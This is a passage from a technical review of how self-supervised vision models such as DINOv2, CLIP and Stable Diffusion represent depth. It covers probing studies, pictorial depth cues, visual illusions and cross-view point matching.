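With the linear probe, as with the dense one, networks trained by self-distillation do well and those trained by image-text matching do badly. For the ViT-B version of DINOv2, the dense probe had an error of 0.336 metres and the linear one 0.416, so the dense probe's extra layers and convolutions removed about a fifth of the error. This figure is rough because the papers differ in other details. But even the linear probe on DINOv2 had a lower error than the dense probes on Stable Diffusion (0.480) and CLIP (0.945). Most of the computation of depth must therefore happen in DINOv2's own layers rather than in the probe, even if depth is being inferred from the outlines of objects, as seemed possible earlier.

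A model's size matters less than its training method. The smallest DINOv3 model, with 21 million weights, has an error of 0.403 metres, which is lower than the error of a Web-DINO model with over 300 times as many weights. However, the small DINOv3 model was trained to imitate the largest one, so it benefited indirectly from a very large training run.

A linear probe trained and tested on NYUv2 may still exploit regularities specific to that dataset. Siméoni and colleagues avoided this by attaching a larger decoder to a frozen DINOv3 and training the decoder only on computer-generated scenes, for which the exact depth is known. They then scored relative depth on real photographs from five datasets. The δ1 accuracy was 98.0% on NYUv2, 96.7% on KITTI and 82.2% on DIODE, the hardest of the five. Depth Anything V2, a leading depth estimator whose encoder is also adjusted during training, scored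 97.9% on NYUv2 and 94.7% on KITTI. The decoder is far more powerful than a probe, so these figures are weak evidence of how simply DINOv3 encodes depth, but they show that the readout doesn't depend on having seen the test dataset's rooms. General rules of layout could still have helped, because floors are at the bottom of the image in rendered rooms too.

### Where in the network depth is easiest to read

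Siméoni and colleagues also trained a linear layer on the output of each of the 40 layers of their largest model. Scores for naming and outlining objects rose up to the last layer, while depth estimates were best around layer 32 and then got slightly worse. Two other tasks that depend on position and shape peaked at the same point. They suggest using an earlier layer for such tasks, although the last layer is nearly as good.

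Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination*, studied a smaller DINOv3 with 24 layers and came to a different conclusion, that deeper layers hold richer and more explicit 3D information. For each layer and each of 100 NYUv2 photographs, they fitted a separate linear regression from the patch features to the photograph's depths. The R² kept rising towards the last layer.

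I would trust the regression less than the layer-by-layer probes, for a reason that comes down to counting.

At its native size of 640 by 480 pixels, an NYUv2 photograph gives 1,200 patches, and each regression fits them with 1,024 features. If the regression is scored on the same patches it was fitted to, 1,024 columns of random numbers would reach an R² of about 0.85. Fitting each photograph separately also doesn't require the network to encode depth the same way in every room, whereas a normal probe uses one set of weights for all rooms.

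A second analysis by Wang and colleagues avoids the counting problem. They averaged the features of each photograph, measured how much these averages differed between every pair of photographs, and compared this with how much the depth maps differed. The agreement again grew in deeper layers. But bathrooms have different depth maps from classrooms, so features that only identified the type of room would also produce some agreement. The two models also differ because the smaller one was trained to imitate the larger one's output. Both studies find that depth is easier to read from later layers than from early ones. Whether it becomes harder to read again before the last layer probably depends on the model.

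Wang and colleagues built a depth estimator that combines the last layer with the four earlier layers that resemble it least. This lowered the error from 0.212 to 0.206 metres on NYUv2 and from 1.794 to 1.711 metres on KITTI. The gains are consistent but small, so the usual practice of reading evenly spaced layers can't reduce accuracy much.

### Why CLIP does so badly

CLIP's poor depth scores depend heavily on the type of network. El Banani and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images. The transformer had a δ1 of 52.5% on NYUv2, while the ConvNeXt, which repeatedly combines each place in the image with its neighbours, had 78.1%. The transformer's predictions were nearly flat, but the ConvNeXt's looked like depth maps. The ConvNeXt also scored higher on NAVI depth (45.2% against 24.3%) and NYUv2 normals (43.5% against 30.1%).

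They examined the other likely causes and found none sufficient. Transformers trained on three different caption collections all did badly, while Stable Diffusion did well after training on LAION, so the captions are not the cause. SigLIP avoids CLIP's method of comparing each image with a whole batch of captions but reached only 63.8%, which rules out that method as the cause. DeiT III shows that a network can learn about categories and still encode depth. Altering the training images more heavily added four points to the ConvNeXt version, but they had no transformer version to test this on.

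Transformers sometimes do better than convolutional networks on depth. Among networks trained on labels, the transformer DeiT III beat ConvNeXt by 86.9% to 80.2%. Siméoni and colleagues trained both types to imitate DINOv3, and at the base size the transformer had the lower linear-probe error, 0.373 metres against 0.420. A convolutional masked autoencoder beat the transformer-based MAE by 82.7% to 67.9%, but it was trained on more images and, judging by the name of the released file, on class labels too.

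One possible explanation is that caption matching lets a transformer's patch features lose information about their own locations. CLIP's training compares the caption with the extra list of numbers that summarises the image, and never scores the final patch features directly. Attention can carry information between any two patches, so the features of a blank wall patch can hold information about the whole picture. Siméoni and colleagues describe patches like this in large transformers, including CLIP. These patches tend to lie in empty background and have unusually large values. ConvNeXt has no extra list, and its features remain more closely tied to a place in the image. But this can't be the full explanation, because DINO and DeiT III also train through the extra list and their patch features give good depth estimates.

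The problem can be repaired without depth labels. PEspatial is a version of PEcore, a newer image-text encoder, trained further to copy the similarities between patches in SAM 2, a model for outlining objects in images and video. The extra training cut the linear-probe error on NYUv2 from 0.590 to 0.362 metres. We can't tell from the depth scores whether this training added the geometry or PEcore already had much of it in a form that a linear probe couldn't read.

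CLIP can do some geometric tasks, as its finger-joint score and OpenCLIP's 99.2 on Zhan and colleagues' region pairs show. Errors that ruin a depth score can leave the order of two regions correct. A depth map that places everything in a room 30% too far away still puts every pair of regions in the right order, but its δ1 is zero because every ratio of predicted to true depth is 1.3 and the limit is 1.25.

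Averaging over a region also helps. If depth estimates for single patches had random errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre, close to CLIP's actual error on NYUv2, only about 35% of patches on a surface 2 metres away would pass the δ1 test. Now consider two regions of 100 patches each, one at 2 metres and one at 2.4, the smallest gap that Zhan and colleagues allowed. If the errors were independent, each region's average would be off by only about 10 centimetres, and comparing the averages would give the right order more than 99% of the time. Real errors in neighbouring patches tend to be correlated, so averaging would help less than this. But Zhan and colleagues also supplied the regions' outlines, which helps because blurred outlines are a large part of what is wrong with CLIP's depth maps.

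The difference in model size probably matters less. CLIP's dense score did not improve from the base to the large transformer, and OpenCLIP's base transformer did as badly as CLIP's. PEcore's linear-probe error was 0.641 metres at the base size, 0.650 at the large size and 0.590 at its largest. Running both tests on one network would settle the question.

### How depth could emerge without depth labels

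Chen and colleagues removed the differences in training data by comparing 22 self-supervised networks that had all trained on ImageNet-1k. Four transformers of the same size finished close together on NYUv2 depth:

- iBOT, which combines DINO's method with predicting the features of hidden patches, scored 81.3%.
- MaskFeat, which predicts the directions of edges in hidden patches, scored 80.4%.
- MoCo v3, which learns to tell altered copies of one photograph from other photographs, scored 80.1%.
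- DINO scored 79.4%.

MAE, with the same architecture and data, scored 66.2%. Two much older methods scored higher with an older convolutional network. RotNet, which is trained to predict how far an image has been rotated, scored 73.2%, and Jigsaw, which is trained to put nine shuffled tiles back in order, scored 71.2%.

So self-distillation is not unique. MAE and MaskFeat both hide patches and train in a similar way, but MAE has to reproduce the missing pixels, while MaskFeat has to predict a histogram of edge directions, which leaves out most of the colour and exact brightness. Chen and colleagues credit this target for MaskFeat's strong results. MaskFeat also had the highest share of accurate normals on NYUv2, at 53.6%. DINO, iBOT and MoCo v3 don't have to reproduce pixels either. Perhaps depth becomes easier to read when a network can ignore exact colours and has to keep track of shapes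 and boundaries. But this doesn't explain why CLIP's transformer does so badly, since CLIP doesn't have to reproduce pixels either.

The patch objective that DINOv2 adopted from iBOT seems to help a little. iBOT beat DINO by about two points in Chen and colleagues' tests and by three and a half in El Banani and colleagues', but DINO already captured most of the depth information without that objective.

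Models that get better at recognition don't always get better at estimating depth. Chen and colleagues found that among contrastive methods such as MoCo, depth and surface normal scores tended to fall even as ImageNet accuracy rose by more than ten points. Depth can also improve without better recognition. In DINOv3, Gram anchoring, which restores the pattern of similarities between patches from earlier in training, cut depth error by about 8% while ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 88.2% to 88.0%.

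El Banani and colleagues suggest that these networks may simply be good "image models", and that features good for telling things apart may be enough to recover visible surfaces. Chen and colleagues' results fit this, since the networks that were better at separating objects from their backgrounds also tended to be better at depth. A network that represents each object's boundary, identity and position in the frame already has much of the information needed to estimate depth, even if it doesn't represent distance separately.

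### DINOv2's training data and NYUv2

DINOv2 has an advantage over the ImageNet-1k models because its training images were selected using NYUv2. The selection process searches a large pool for images similar to a set of seed images, so it can supply many more pictures of furnished rooms than a random sample would.

Siméoni and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of selection, but not on depth. Selecting images by similarity to seed datasets raised one measure of ImageNet accuracy from 80.1% to 84.0%, compared with training on the raw pool. Accuracy on ObjectNet, a deliberately difficult set of photographs, rose only from 70.3% to 70.7%. If the same holds for depth, a good score on NYUv2 would overstate how well DINOv2 does on unfamiliar kinds of scene.

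The selection can't account for most of DINOv2's result. DINO and iBOT encode depth well after training on ImageNet-1k alone. On NYUv2 depth, the large iBOT trained on ImageNet-22k, whose images weren't chosen to resemble NYUv2, came within four points of the large DINOv2. DINOv2's lead over it was no smaller on NAVI (71.4% to 66.3%), where the images show single objects and extra photographs of rooms should help much less.

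Web-DINO's results suggest the opposite. It used the same general method with seven billion weights and uncurated data, and its depth error was a quarter higher than DINOv2's. The higher error may come from the uncurated data, or from the loss of patch quality that Siméoni and colleagues found when they trained large models for a long time. Retraining DINOv2 without the images retrieved for NYUv2 would distinguish between these explanations.

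## Which image cues carry the depth signal

Put a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, pointing level, with a focal length of 500 pixels. If a point on the road appears y pixels below the horizon, the pinhole formula gives its depth as

Z = fh/y

where f is the focal length and h the camera's height. A point 50 pixels below the horizon is 500 × 1.5 / 50 = 15 metres away, and a point 150 pixels below it is 5 metres away. A probe that read nothing but vertical position would get every point on this road right. It would also get the cars right if it used the spot where the tyres meet the road.

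Raising the camera to 3 metres doubles the depth of the ground seen at each pixel, so the true depths become 30 and 10 metres, while the probe still gives 15 and 5. *DAPM* (2026), a depth method for drones, uses this proportionality between height and depth to supply the network with the ground depth expected at each height. Tilting the camera causes a different error, because it moves the horizon in the frame. If the camera is at its original height and tips up by two degrees, the point at 15 metres drops from 50 to 68 pixels below the centre of the picture, and the probe's estimate falls to 11 metres. Tipping the camera down by two degrees instead raises the estimate to 23 metres.

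Apparent size is a second cue to depth. An object of real height S that is s pixels tall in the image is at a depth of fS/s, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 500, a car 1.5 metres tall that spans 50 pixels is 15 metres away, whatever the camera's height. The estimate is wrong for toy cars and other objects of unexpected size. Since the two cues fail in different circumstances, an experimenter can make them conflict and see which one a network's estimates follow.

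### Moving and resizing cars

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, tested MonoDepth, an early network trained to estimate depth in KITTI's street scenes. They cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into empty stretches of road in other images, at one to three times their original distance. To double a car's distance from the camera, they halved its size in the image and halved how far below the horizon it touched the road. In a second set of images they moved the car but kept its size, and in a third they shrank it without moving the point where it touched the road.

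When position and size changed together, MonoDepth's distance estimates stayed close to the intended distance. When only the position changed, the estimates were slightly too large and more scattered. When only the size changed, the estimates did not change.

Vertical position clearly dominated, although the extra scatter suggests that size had some influence. The training data probably explain much of this. KITTI's camera was fixed to one car, so its height never changed and vertical position was an almost perfect guide to distance. The result may not apply to DINOv2, which learned from photographs taken at many heights, where vertical position would be a less reliable guide.

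MonoDepth corrected only partly for camera tilt. Van Dijk and de Croon imitated a tilt of two or three degrees by cropping the images higher or lower. The horizon implied by the depth map moved by only 71% of the true shift, which changed the estimated distances to cars. The network also needed a strong edge where an object met the ground. A fridge and a dog pasted onto the road were missing from the depth map until the researchers painted a dark shadow under them. A car with only its bottom and side edges left produced nearly the same depth map as a whole car.

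*CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) varied the camera's height instead. It tested GUP Net, a vehicle detector trained only at car height, on an existing set of simulated driving scenes with camera heights ranging from that of a small robot to that of a truck. On average, GUP Net placed vehicles 0.63 metres too near when the camera was 0.76 metres higher, and 0.53 metres too far away when it was 0.70 metres lower. These are the errors to expect from a detector that relies partly on vertical position, because a higher camera makes a car appear lower in the frame, where nearby cars usually are.

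The errors are too small for position to be the only cue. If the training height was about 1.5 metres, a detector that used position alone would place every car about a third too near, an error of nearly 7 metres for a car 20 metres away. Other cues, probably including size, must have reduced the error. Still, the detector's score on a strict measure of 3D detection fell from 53.8 to 7.2 with the higher camera, and supplying the true depths raised it to 39.0.

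As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues average the detector's depth with a second estimate, calculated from the ground formula and the known camera height. They argue that the two estimates err in opposite directions, so the errors cancel. However, their derivation includes the change in camera height but omits the matching shift of the contact point in the image. With both included, the ground formula is exact at every height. The opposite error they observed therefore probably arises because the network misplaces the contact point at unfamiliar heights. Averaging works in their tests, but it depends on the two errors being about the same size.

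### Six cues in frozen features

MonoDepth and GUP Net both trained on depth. To look for cues in models that mostly did not, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, probed 20 pretrained models on six tasks, one for each cue:

- **Elevation:** find the horizon line, even where buildings hide it.
- **Light and shadow:** decide whether a given shadow belongs to a given object.
- **Occlusion:** decide whether something partly hides a given object.
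- **Perspective:** find the point where parallel lines seem to meet.
- **Size:** decide which of two objects is larger in reality.
- **Texture gradient:** decide which of two patches on a textured surface is nearer. The texture looks finer and denser farther away.

Danier and colleagues used small nonlinear networks as probes because a linear probe scored close to chance on shadows. For each model and task, they used validation images to choose the best of four layers, then trained the probe five times and averaged the scores. The table shows seven of the models. The last column is δ1 on NYUv2 from a linear probe on the final layer, so its values are lower than those from the dense probe in the previous section.

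| Model | Elevation | Shadow | Occlusion | Perspective | Size | Texture | NYUv2 depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 81.0 | 96.9 | 83.5 | 90.0 | 94.1 |
| DINOv2 | 79.1 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 94.5 | 83.6 | 80.3 | 87.8 |
| DUSt3R | 74.7 | 76.8 | 76.0 | 95.5 | 80.3 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| Stable Diffusion | 69.5 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 93.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 | 74.6 |
| CroCo | 56.6 | 78.3 | 69.2 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 92.4 | 68.0 |
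| MAE | 51.0 | 75.7 | 68.1 | 66.9 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 56.4 |
| CLIP | 27.6 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 68.4 | 66.7 | 44.2 |

DINOv2 has the second-highest average of the 20 models, behind Depth Anything V2, which was trained on depth. It is weaker on texture gradient, where it ranks tenth, below the older related models DINO (85.0) and iBOT (85.2). The best model on that task is CroCo, which learns to fill in hidden parts of one view of a scene using another view. DUSt3R, which reconstructs scenes from pairs of images, also does well. Danier and colleagues suggest that training on the same surface from several viewpoints helps a model encode fine surface detail.

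The texture task is the only one of the six that directly tests which of two places is nearer, so its result deserves the most attention. Danier and colleagues flipped the images at random so that the higher patch was not always the farther one. DINOv2 scored 80.3%, against 50% for guessing, so its features hold some depth information that does not come from vertical position. CroCo is also good at texture gradients, but its depth score is much lower, so that skill isn't enough for estimating depth in a room.

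The other tasks test for information that could help with depth, but a model may encode that information without using it for depth. For example, a probe can often predict that a van is larger than a car from features that identify vans and cars, without estimating distance.

Across the 20 models, scores on every cue correlated moderately or strongly with depth accuracy. This may be because better models do better at everything, rather than because the models infer depth from these cues. Danier and colleagues respond that the cue scores correlated only weakly with accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs. But that accuracy is a poor measure of general quality here, because they used only the patch features. CLIP scored 0.59% this way, although it is a strong classifier when one uses its summary of the whole image.

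As a more direct test, they trained DINOv2 and CLIP further on the six tasks to see whether depth estimates improved. The retrained DINOv2 alone did slightly worse on NYUv2 (87.1%, down from 87.8%). Joining the old and new features raised the score to 88.5%, while joining the old features to random noise gave 87.6%, so the gain did not come merely from giving the probe a larger input. For CLIP, the joined features scored 44.3%, up from 43.8%. Some images in the size task also come from NYUv2, so DIW, a collection of varied web photographs, is a fairer test. On DIW, the joined features cut the rate of wrong depth orderings from 12.0% to 11.7% for DINOv2 and from 35.3% to 33.5% for CLIP.

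The gains are small, and noise is a weak control because combining two differently trained versions of a network often works better than using either alone, whatever the second one learned. Retraining on an equally large set of labels unrelated to depth would show whether the cues themselves mattered.

### One cue at a time

Most natural photographs contain several depth cues, which makes it hard to credit any single one. Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, inspected 100 random DepthCues images and found that 60 to 80% of them contained occlusion, height in the picture, relative size and linear perspective. Their own dataset, O3-D, starts from a view with no usable cue. Five objects of the same kind stand on a level surface, and one is larger but farther away, so that all five look equally distant from the camera. The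 researchers then add one or two cues, for example by raising the camera to add height in the picture, or by switching on a light so that near objects cast shadows on far ones.

Depth Anything V2 served as the reference model. Its accuracy at judging whether the odd object was nearer or farther was 52% with no cue, 65% with one and 74% with two. The 65% is an average over single cues that differed widely. Height in the picture alone gave about 99% and relative size about 91%. If the cues carry equal weight in the average, the other six must average around 55%, barely better than guessing. One of the six is focus blur, which can't reveal which object is nearer without further information.

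So even a network trained on depth seems to order objects by depth mostly from the two cues in the opening example, at least for small objects on a tabletop-like surface. But accuracy was 96.6% on real photographs that Liu and colleagues staged to contain only one or two cues, against 70.9% on the renderings. The real scenes may have contained cues that the researchers failed to remove, or the renderings may have looked too unlike the model's training images.

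### Sparse concepts behind a depth readout

Danier and colleagues chose the cues first and then looked for them. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, worked in the other direction, starting from whatever a depth readout uses in DINOv2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each patch's 768 numbers as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Theirs has 32,000 entries, which they call concepts, and uses about eight at a time:

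h ≈ Σ_i z_i D_i

Here D_i is the direction of concept i, and z_i ≥ 0 is how strongly the concept is active at that patch. The combinations reproduce over 88% of the variance in the features.

A linear depth readout w · h + b then splits into one contribution per concept, z_i (w · D_i). Fel and colleagues ranked the concepts by their average contribution and took the top 100. To find out what activates them, they altered the images. One filter blurred away shadows, another smoothed surfaces but kept the outlines of objects, and another kept only fine detail, which brings out the lines of perspective. The concepts fell into three main groups according to which changes affected them:

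- **Projective concepts** respond to converging lines.
- **Shadow concepts** respond to cast shadows and soft gradients of light.
- **Frequency concepts** respond to sudden changes between smooth and detailed regions, such as a sharp object in front of a blurred background.

Some concepts responded to a mixture of these. The result is good evidence that depth information in DINOv2 comes from several kinds of image structure rather than from one rule about floors. But because the ranking uses average contributions, a concept that added the same two metres at every patch would rank near the top even though it could not help tell near from far. Ranking by how much each contribution varies from patch to patch would avoid this.

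Vertical position is missing from the three groups, although O3-D suggests that it matters a great deal. It does appear elsewhere in the dictionary, where Fel and colleagues found three concepts that were active across the whole dataset and marked whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the picture. A depth readout could use the bottom concept to apply the rule that floor pixels are close.

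Fel and colleagues altered the images rather than the concepts, so their experiment shows what activates a concept. It does not show how inaccurate the depth estimate would be if a misleading shadow activated a concept in the wrong place.

### When cues conflict

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, tested 11 models that answer questions about images. They rendered rooms containing two objects and set depth, apparent size and vertical position independently. In the hardest scenes, the two objects had the same apparent size and the nearer one was higher in the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B picked the nearer object in only 42.8% of these scenes, compared with 94.4% of scenes where both cues matched the true depth order. Accuracy fell in all five families of models, usually more for misleading position than for misleading size. Position was the more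 reliable cue in their real photographs, where the lower object was nearer in 76% of pairs with a clear difference in vertical position, while the larger object was nearer in only 58% of pairs with a clear difference in size.

Unlike its answers, the model's internal features reflected depth order even when two of the strongest cues failed. Zou and Marttinen trained a linear probe on the difference between the two objects' features, using scenes where neither size nor position predicted depth. The probe was right 99.0% of the time on scenes with misleading position.

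The depth signal could come from another simple cue. The rendered rooms had a light attached to the camera and fog that thickened with distance, so nearer objects would tend to look brighter and clearer. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in isolating one cue, in a well-known test that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The textures still contained pieces of outline and filled the background, so a model's choice did not show a preference for texture alone.

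Photographs give a better idea of how much depth information remains when position is misleading, because they contain no artificial fog. On photographs, the probe scored 82.6% and the model's answers 75.0%, a much smaller gap than in the renderings. The probe's score fell to 40.3% when the researchers replaced each photograph with plain grey but kept the objects' locations, so its success depended on the picture. It is unclear how much of that success is due to the vision encoder. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear probe scored 74.0% on the encoder's output and 99.7% just after the step that converts that output for the language model.

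Pictures of scenes are a harder test, because a good photograph of a corridor contains nearly all the cues of a real corridor. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) filmed printed pictures, screens playing video, and paintings on walls and floors, and measured the true depth with a laser sensor. They scored each method by its error in disparity, the shift of a point between the left and right views of a stereo camera. Depth Anything V2, which uses one view, had an average error of 5.8 pixels, compared with 1.6 to 2.4 for conventional stereo methods, which match points between the two views.

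The failures of DUSt3R and VGGT are more informative because these networks can compare two views, which is enough to show that a poster is flat. Yet their errors were 6.7 and 6.2 pixels, no better than the single-image model's. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards single-image cues. A general weakness in measuring disparity is unlikely to explain VGGT's result, because on ordinary surfaces in another dataset, Booster, its average error was 3.3 pixels, close to the stereo methods' 2.8 to 3.5.

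Stereo matching also fails on Booster's shiny and transparent objects. A point seen through glass or reflected in a mirror shifts between views as if it were at a different depth from the glass or mirror itself. With stereo matching, the share of pixels with an error above 2 pixels was 12–20% on other surfaces and 67–73% on transparent ones. Depth Anything V2 also did much worse on transparent surfaces, where its share rose from 47% to 78%. Recognizing mirrors and windows would help here in a way that geometry alone would not.

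The surrounding scene can sometimes keep a depth model from reconstructing a painted illusion as real relief. For *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street art and other painted illusions, and cropped each one four times to remove much of the scene around the painting. In one example, Depth Anything V2 reconstructed a painted road as flat when the whole street was visible, but produced a large bump when only the painted part was. Every family of depth model they tested produced false relief. Their score measures curvature after rescaling the depths within each illusion, so it captures the shape of the relief but not its height.

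Nguyen and colleagues then adjusted about 1% of Depth Anything V2's weights, mostly by training it to flatten the painted areas and leave the rest alone. One pass through 421 scenes cut the curvature score by 94% on scenes held out from training, and accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed. On Yao and colleagues' illusions, the disparity error fell from 5.8 to 1.8 pixels. Because the adjustment was so small, it probably drew on information the network already had, for example about the edges of a painting or the pavement around it. But the network could also have learned to recognise painted surfaces and flatten them, which would fix this failure without improving its general use of depth cues.

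### Cues and a single estimate of depth

A model that relies on cues can still represent depth, since people rely on cues too. Van Dijk and de Croon describe an experiment by Ooi, Wu and He in which people wore prism glasses that shifted their view up or down. They judged distance by how far an object appeared below their expected eye level, so they made much the same kind of error as the probe on the tilted camera. In another experiment, by Sousa, Smeets and Brenner, the apparent size of cubes affected how far away people judged them to be, even though other cues were available and nobody had told them the cubes' real size. *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) found that the errors of selected depth networks partly matched those in human judgments after accounting for true depth.

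Such errors do not show that people lack a sense of distance. People can also reinterpret a cue based on context. In Epstein's experiments in the 1960s, which van Dijk and de Croon also describe, an object lower in view normally looked nearer, but it looked farther away against a background that resembled a ceiling. A fixed rule that lower means nearer could not produce that reversal. It is therefore useful to ask whether a model combines its cues into one depth estimate that stays roughly right when any one cue fails.

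Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024), in *GVDepth*, built a depth network for ground vehicles that does the combining explicitly. It makes one depth map from object size, D_F, and another from vertical position, D_Y, along with an uncertainty for each, Σ_F and Σ_Y. The final estimate at each pixel is

D = (Σ_Y D_F + Σ_F D_Y) / (Σ_Y + Σ_F)

so the less certain cue counts for less. If size gives 12 metres with an uncertainty of 1 and position gives 18 metres with an uncertainty of 3, the result is (3 × 12 + 1 × 18) / 4 = 13.5 metres. This only helps if the uncertainty rises when a cue fails. If someone raised the camera without telling the network, position could be wrong by half and still look perfectly reliable.

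It is still unclear whether frozen encoders combine cues in a comparable way. O3-D shows that Depth Anything V2 can judge depth order from either height or size when the other is uninformative. But that model was trained on depth, and a missing cue is easier to handle than a misleading one. DepthCues cannot settle the question for DINOv2 because it trains a separate probe for each of its six cues, and the probes could succeed by reading unrelated features. Zou and Marttinen come closest to an answer because their probe still works when position is misleading, but they fitted separate probes for renderings and photographs.

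A stronger test would train a probe on scenes where only height in the picture reveals depth, then apply it unchanged to scenes where only size or texture does. If the probe still predicted depth, the features would have to encode depth from these different cues along a shared direction. That would be evidence of a common depth estimate, but showing that the estimate behaves as a scene variable would require an intervention, such as editing depth inside an image generator.

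Adding a car to the raised-camera scene would provide another test. On flat ground, a car of height S seen from a camera at height h covers a fraction S/h of the image distance from its tyres to the horizon, however far away it is. The roof of a 1.5-metre-tall car reaches the horizon when the camera is at 1.5 metres, but only halfway when the camera is at 3 metres. One car of familiar size is therefore enough to work out the camera's height, and with it the depth of the whole road. A model that only averaged its cues would correct its estimate for the car but leave the empty road beside it at half its true distance. If adding the car also doubled the estimated depth of the road, the model would be using the car's size to correct what it infers from position.

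## Matching points across views and recovering a shared 3D space

The same chair can look very different from another side. If a network's features describe the chair itself, a point on one of its legs should have similar features from every side, but if they mostly describe the image, the similarity should fade as the viewpoint changes. In addition to testing depth, El Banani and colleagues measured how quickly the similarity fades, using geometric correspondence, the task of finding the pixels in two images that show the same physical point.

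### Matching features directly

This test needs no trained probe. For each point p in the first image, the researchers find the point q₀ in the second image with the most similar features. They measure similarity by cosine distance D, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. Many of these nearest neighbours are wrong, because p may be hidden in the second image or may look like several other points. To remove doubtful matches they also find the second-nearest neighbour, q₁, and compute

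r = 1 − D(p, q₀) / D(p, q₁)

If the best match is at distance 0.1 and the second-best at 0.4, r is 0.75 and the match is distinctive. If the second-best is at 0.11, r is only 0.09, as might happen with two similar chair legs. The researchers keep the 1,000 matches with the highest r and report recall, the share that land within a set distance of the correct point. They measure that distance in 3D for objects and in pixels for rooms. In a room, an error of one pixel can mean millimetres on a near surface and much more on a far one.

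Direct matching trains no probe, so its results can't be attributed to what a probe learned. But it has its own bias, because cosine distance compares all of the features at once, including any that should change when the camera moves. For example, features that encode depth should change as the camera moves closer, and features that encode surface normals relative to the camera should change as it turns. Poor matching could mean that the features hold little stable information about a point, or that they hold it mixed with information about the view.

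### What happens as the camera moves

The object images come from NAVI. Each pair shows one object in two different settings, rotated by up to 120 degrees. The table gives recall for each range of rotation, using whichever of four layers gave the model its highest average.

| Model | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 90.6 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 32.0 |
| DeiT III, ViT-B | 91.5 | 62.8 | 34.3 | 22.0 |
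| MiDaS, ViT-L | 82.2 | 56.3 | 33.1 | 22.9 |
| SAM, ViT-B | 88.2 | 56.5 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Stable Diffusion | 91.2 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 11.1 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 76.9 | 43.1 | 20.3 | 11.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-B | 42.3 | 26.2 | 16.2 | 10.7 |

Stable Diffusion matches DINOv2 at small rotations and falls to the level of CLIP at large ones. Three very different models all score near 11%, which may be close to what uninformative features would score. Testing an untrained network would have established that baseline.

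The highest possible score is also unclear. On a ball seen from far away, a 90-degree turn hides half of one view's pixels from the other camera, and a 120-degree turn hides three quarters. Any match for a hidden point is wrong, so unless the ratio test removed every hidden point, even perfect features would score well below 100%, and DINOv2's 32% is closer to the maximum than it seems.

Hidden surfaces can't explain every matching failure, though. In one example, the main change is that a toy eagle has been rotated within the picture, as if someone had turned the photograph on its side. The same surface stays in view, yet Stable Diffusion and SAM match it very badly.

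DINOv2's last few layers make its features a little less precise about location but much more stable across views. Three quarters of the way through the network, recall is 94.4% at the smallest rotations and 20.5% at the largest. At the last layer, it is 90.6% at the smallest and 32.0% at the largest. One would expect this pattern if the last few layers increasingly encode what part of the object a patch shows.

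That kind of stability helps less in rooms, because a feature that represents "wall" or "carpet" is of little use for finding one particular spot on the wall. On ScanNet, a set of indoor videos with measured depth, Stable Diffusion's best layer matched 66.4% of points when the camera had turned by less than 15 degrees, compared with 55.3% for SAM and 47.1% for DINOv2. Above 60 degrees, no model reached 15%, and the best was MiDaS, which was trained on depth.

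A network that estimates depth well from single images may still match points poorly across views. Across all the networks in the study, scores for depth and surface normals correlated strongly with each other but much less with scores for matching across large changes of view. El Banani and colleagues conclude that the features are consistent between similar views but not in 3D.

### The right kind of part in the wrong place

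Earlier work had found that the same models are good at semantic correspondence, such as matching the left ear of one dog to the left ear of another. This seems to require some knowledge of 3D structure, since an ear is left or right only relative to the rest of the dog. On SPair-71k, a standard benchmark for the task, DINOv2's recall was 62.4% for pairs seen from similar viewpoints and 53.3% for pairs seen from very different ones, a far smaller drop than on NAVI.

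The benchmark is easier, however. People chose labelled points that are easy to identify, such as beaks and tails. A match typically counts as correct if its distance from the correct point is within 10 to 20% of the size of the object's bounding box, an area that can contain several labelled points. Photographers also tend to take animals and people from the front, so a left ear usually appears on the same side of the picture.

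El Banani and colleagues therefore also recorded which labelled point lay closest to each predicted match for Stable Diffusion on chairs, where several legs and seat corners are often visible together. Most matches were right when the two chairs faced roughly the same way. When they faced different ways, the network still matched legs to legs and seat corners to seat corners, but often the wrong ones. The leg on the right of one picture tended to match the leg on the right of the other, even when these were different legs of the chair. The features seem to combine the type of part with its position in the picture.

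Aeroplanes show how this produces left-right confusion. The two horizontal stabilisers on the tail are near mirror images, and the left one appears on the left of the picture from behind but on the right from the front. Telling them apart requires knowing which way the aeroplane is pointing, and Stable Diffusion's features confused them when the viewpoint changed a lot. The features still matched the vertical stabiliser correctly. It looks much like the other two, but there is only one, and it points upwards in nearly every photograph.

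In pictures of horses, Stable Diffusion matched knees to the wrong knees and hooves to the wrong hooves even between similar viewpoints, because a running horse's legs are arranged differently in each picture. This problem can be harder to see with cars. A photograph seldom shows both front wheels clearly, so "wheel, towards the left of the car" is usually enough to pick the right one.

El Banani and colleagues suspect a link to the Janus problem, in which methods that build 3D objects with an image generator produce animals with two faces. If the features for an ear don't depend on which side of the head it is on, the same ear can be part of both faces.

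These confusion results cover only Stable Diffusion, so they don't show how often DINOv2 makes the same mistakes. DINOv2 does worse on NAVI than on SPair-71k at large rotations, which is consistent with it making them, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to confirm this.

### What a little 3D training repairs

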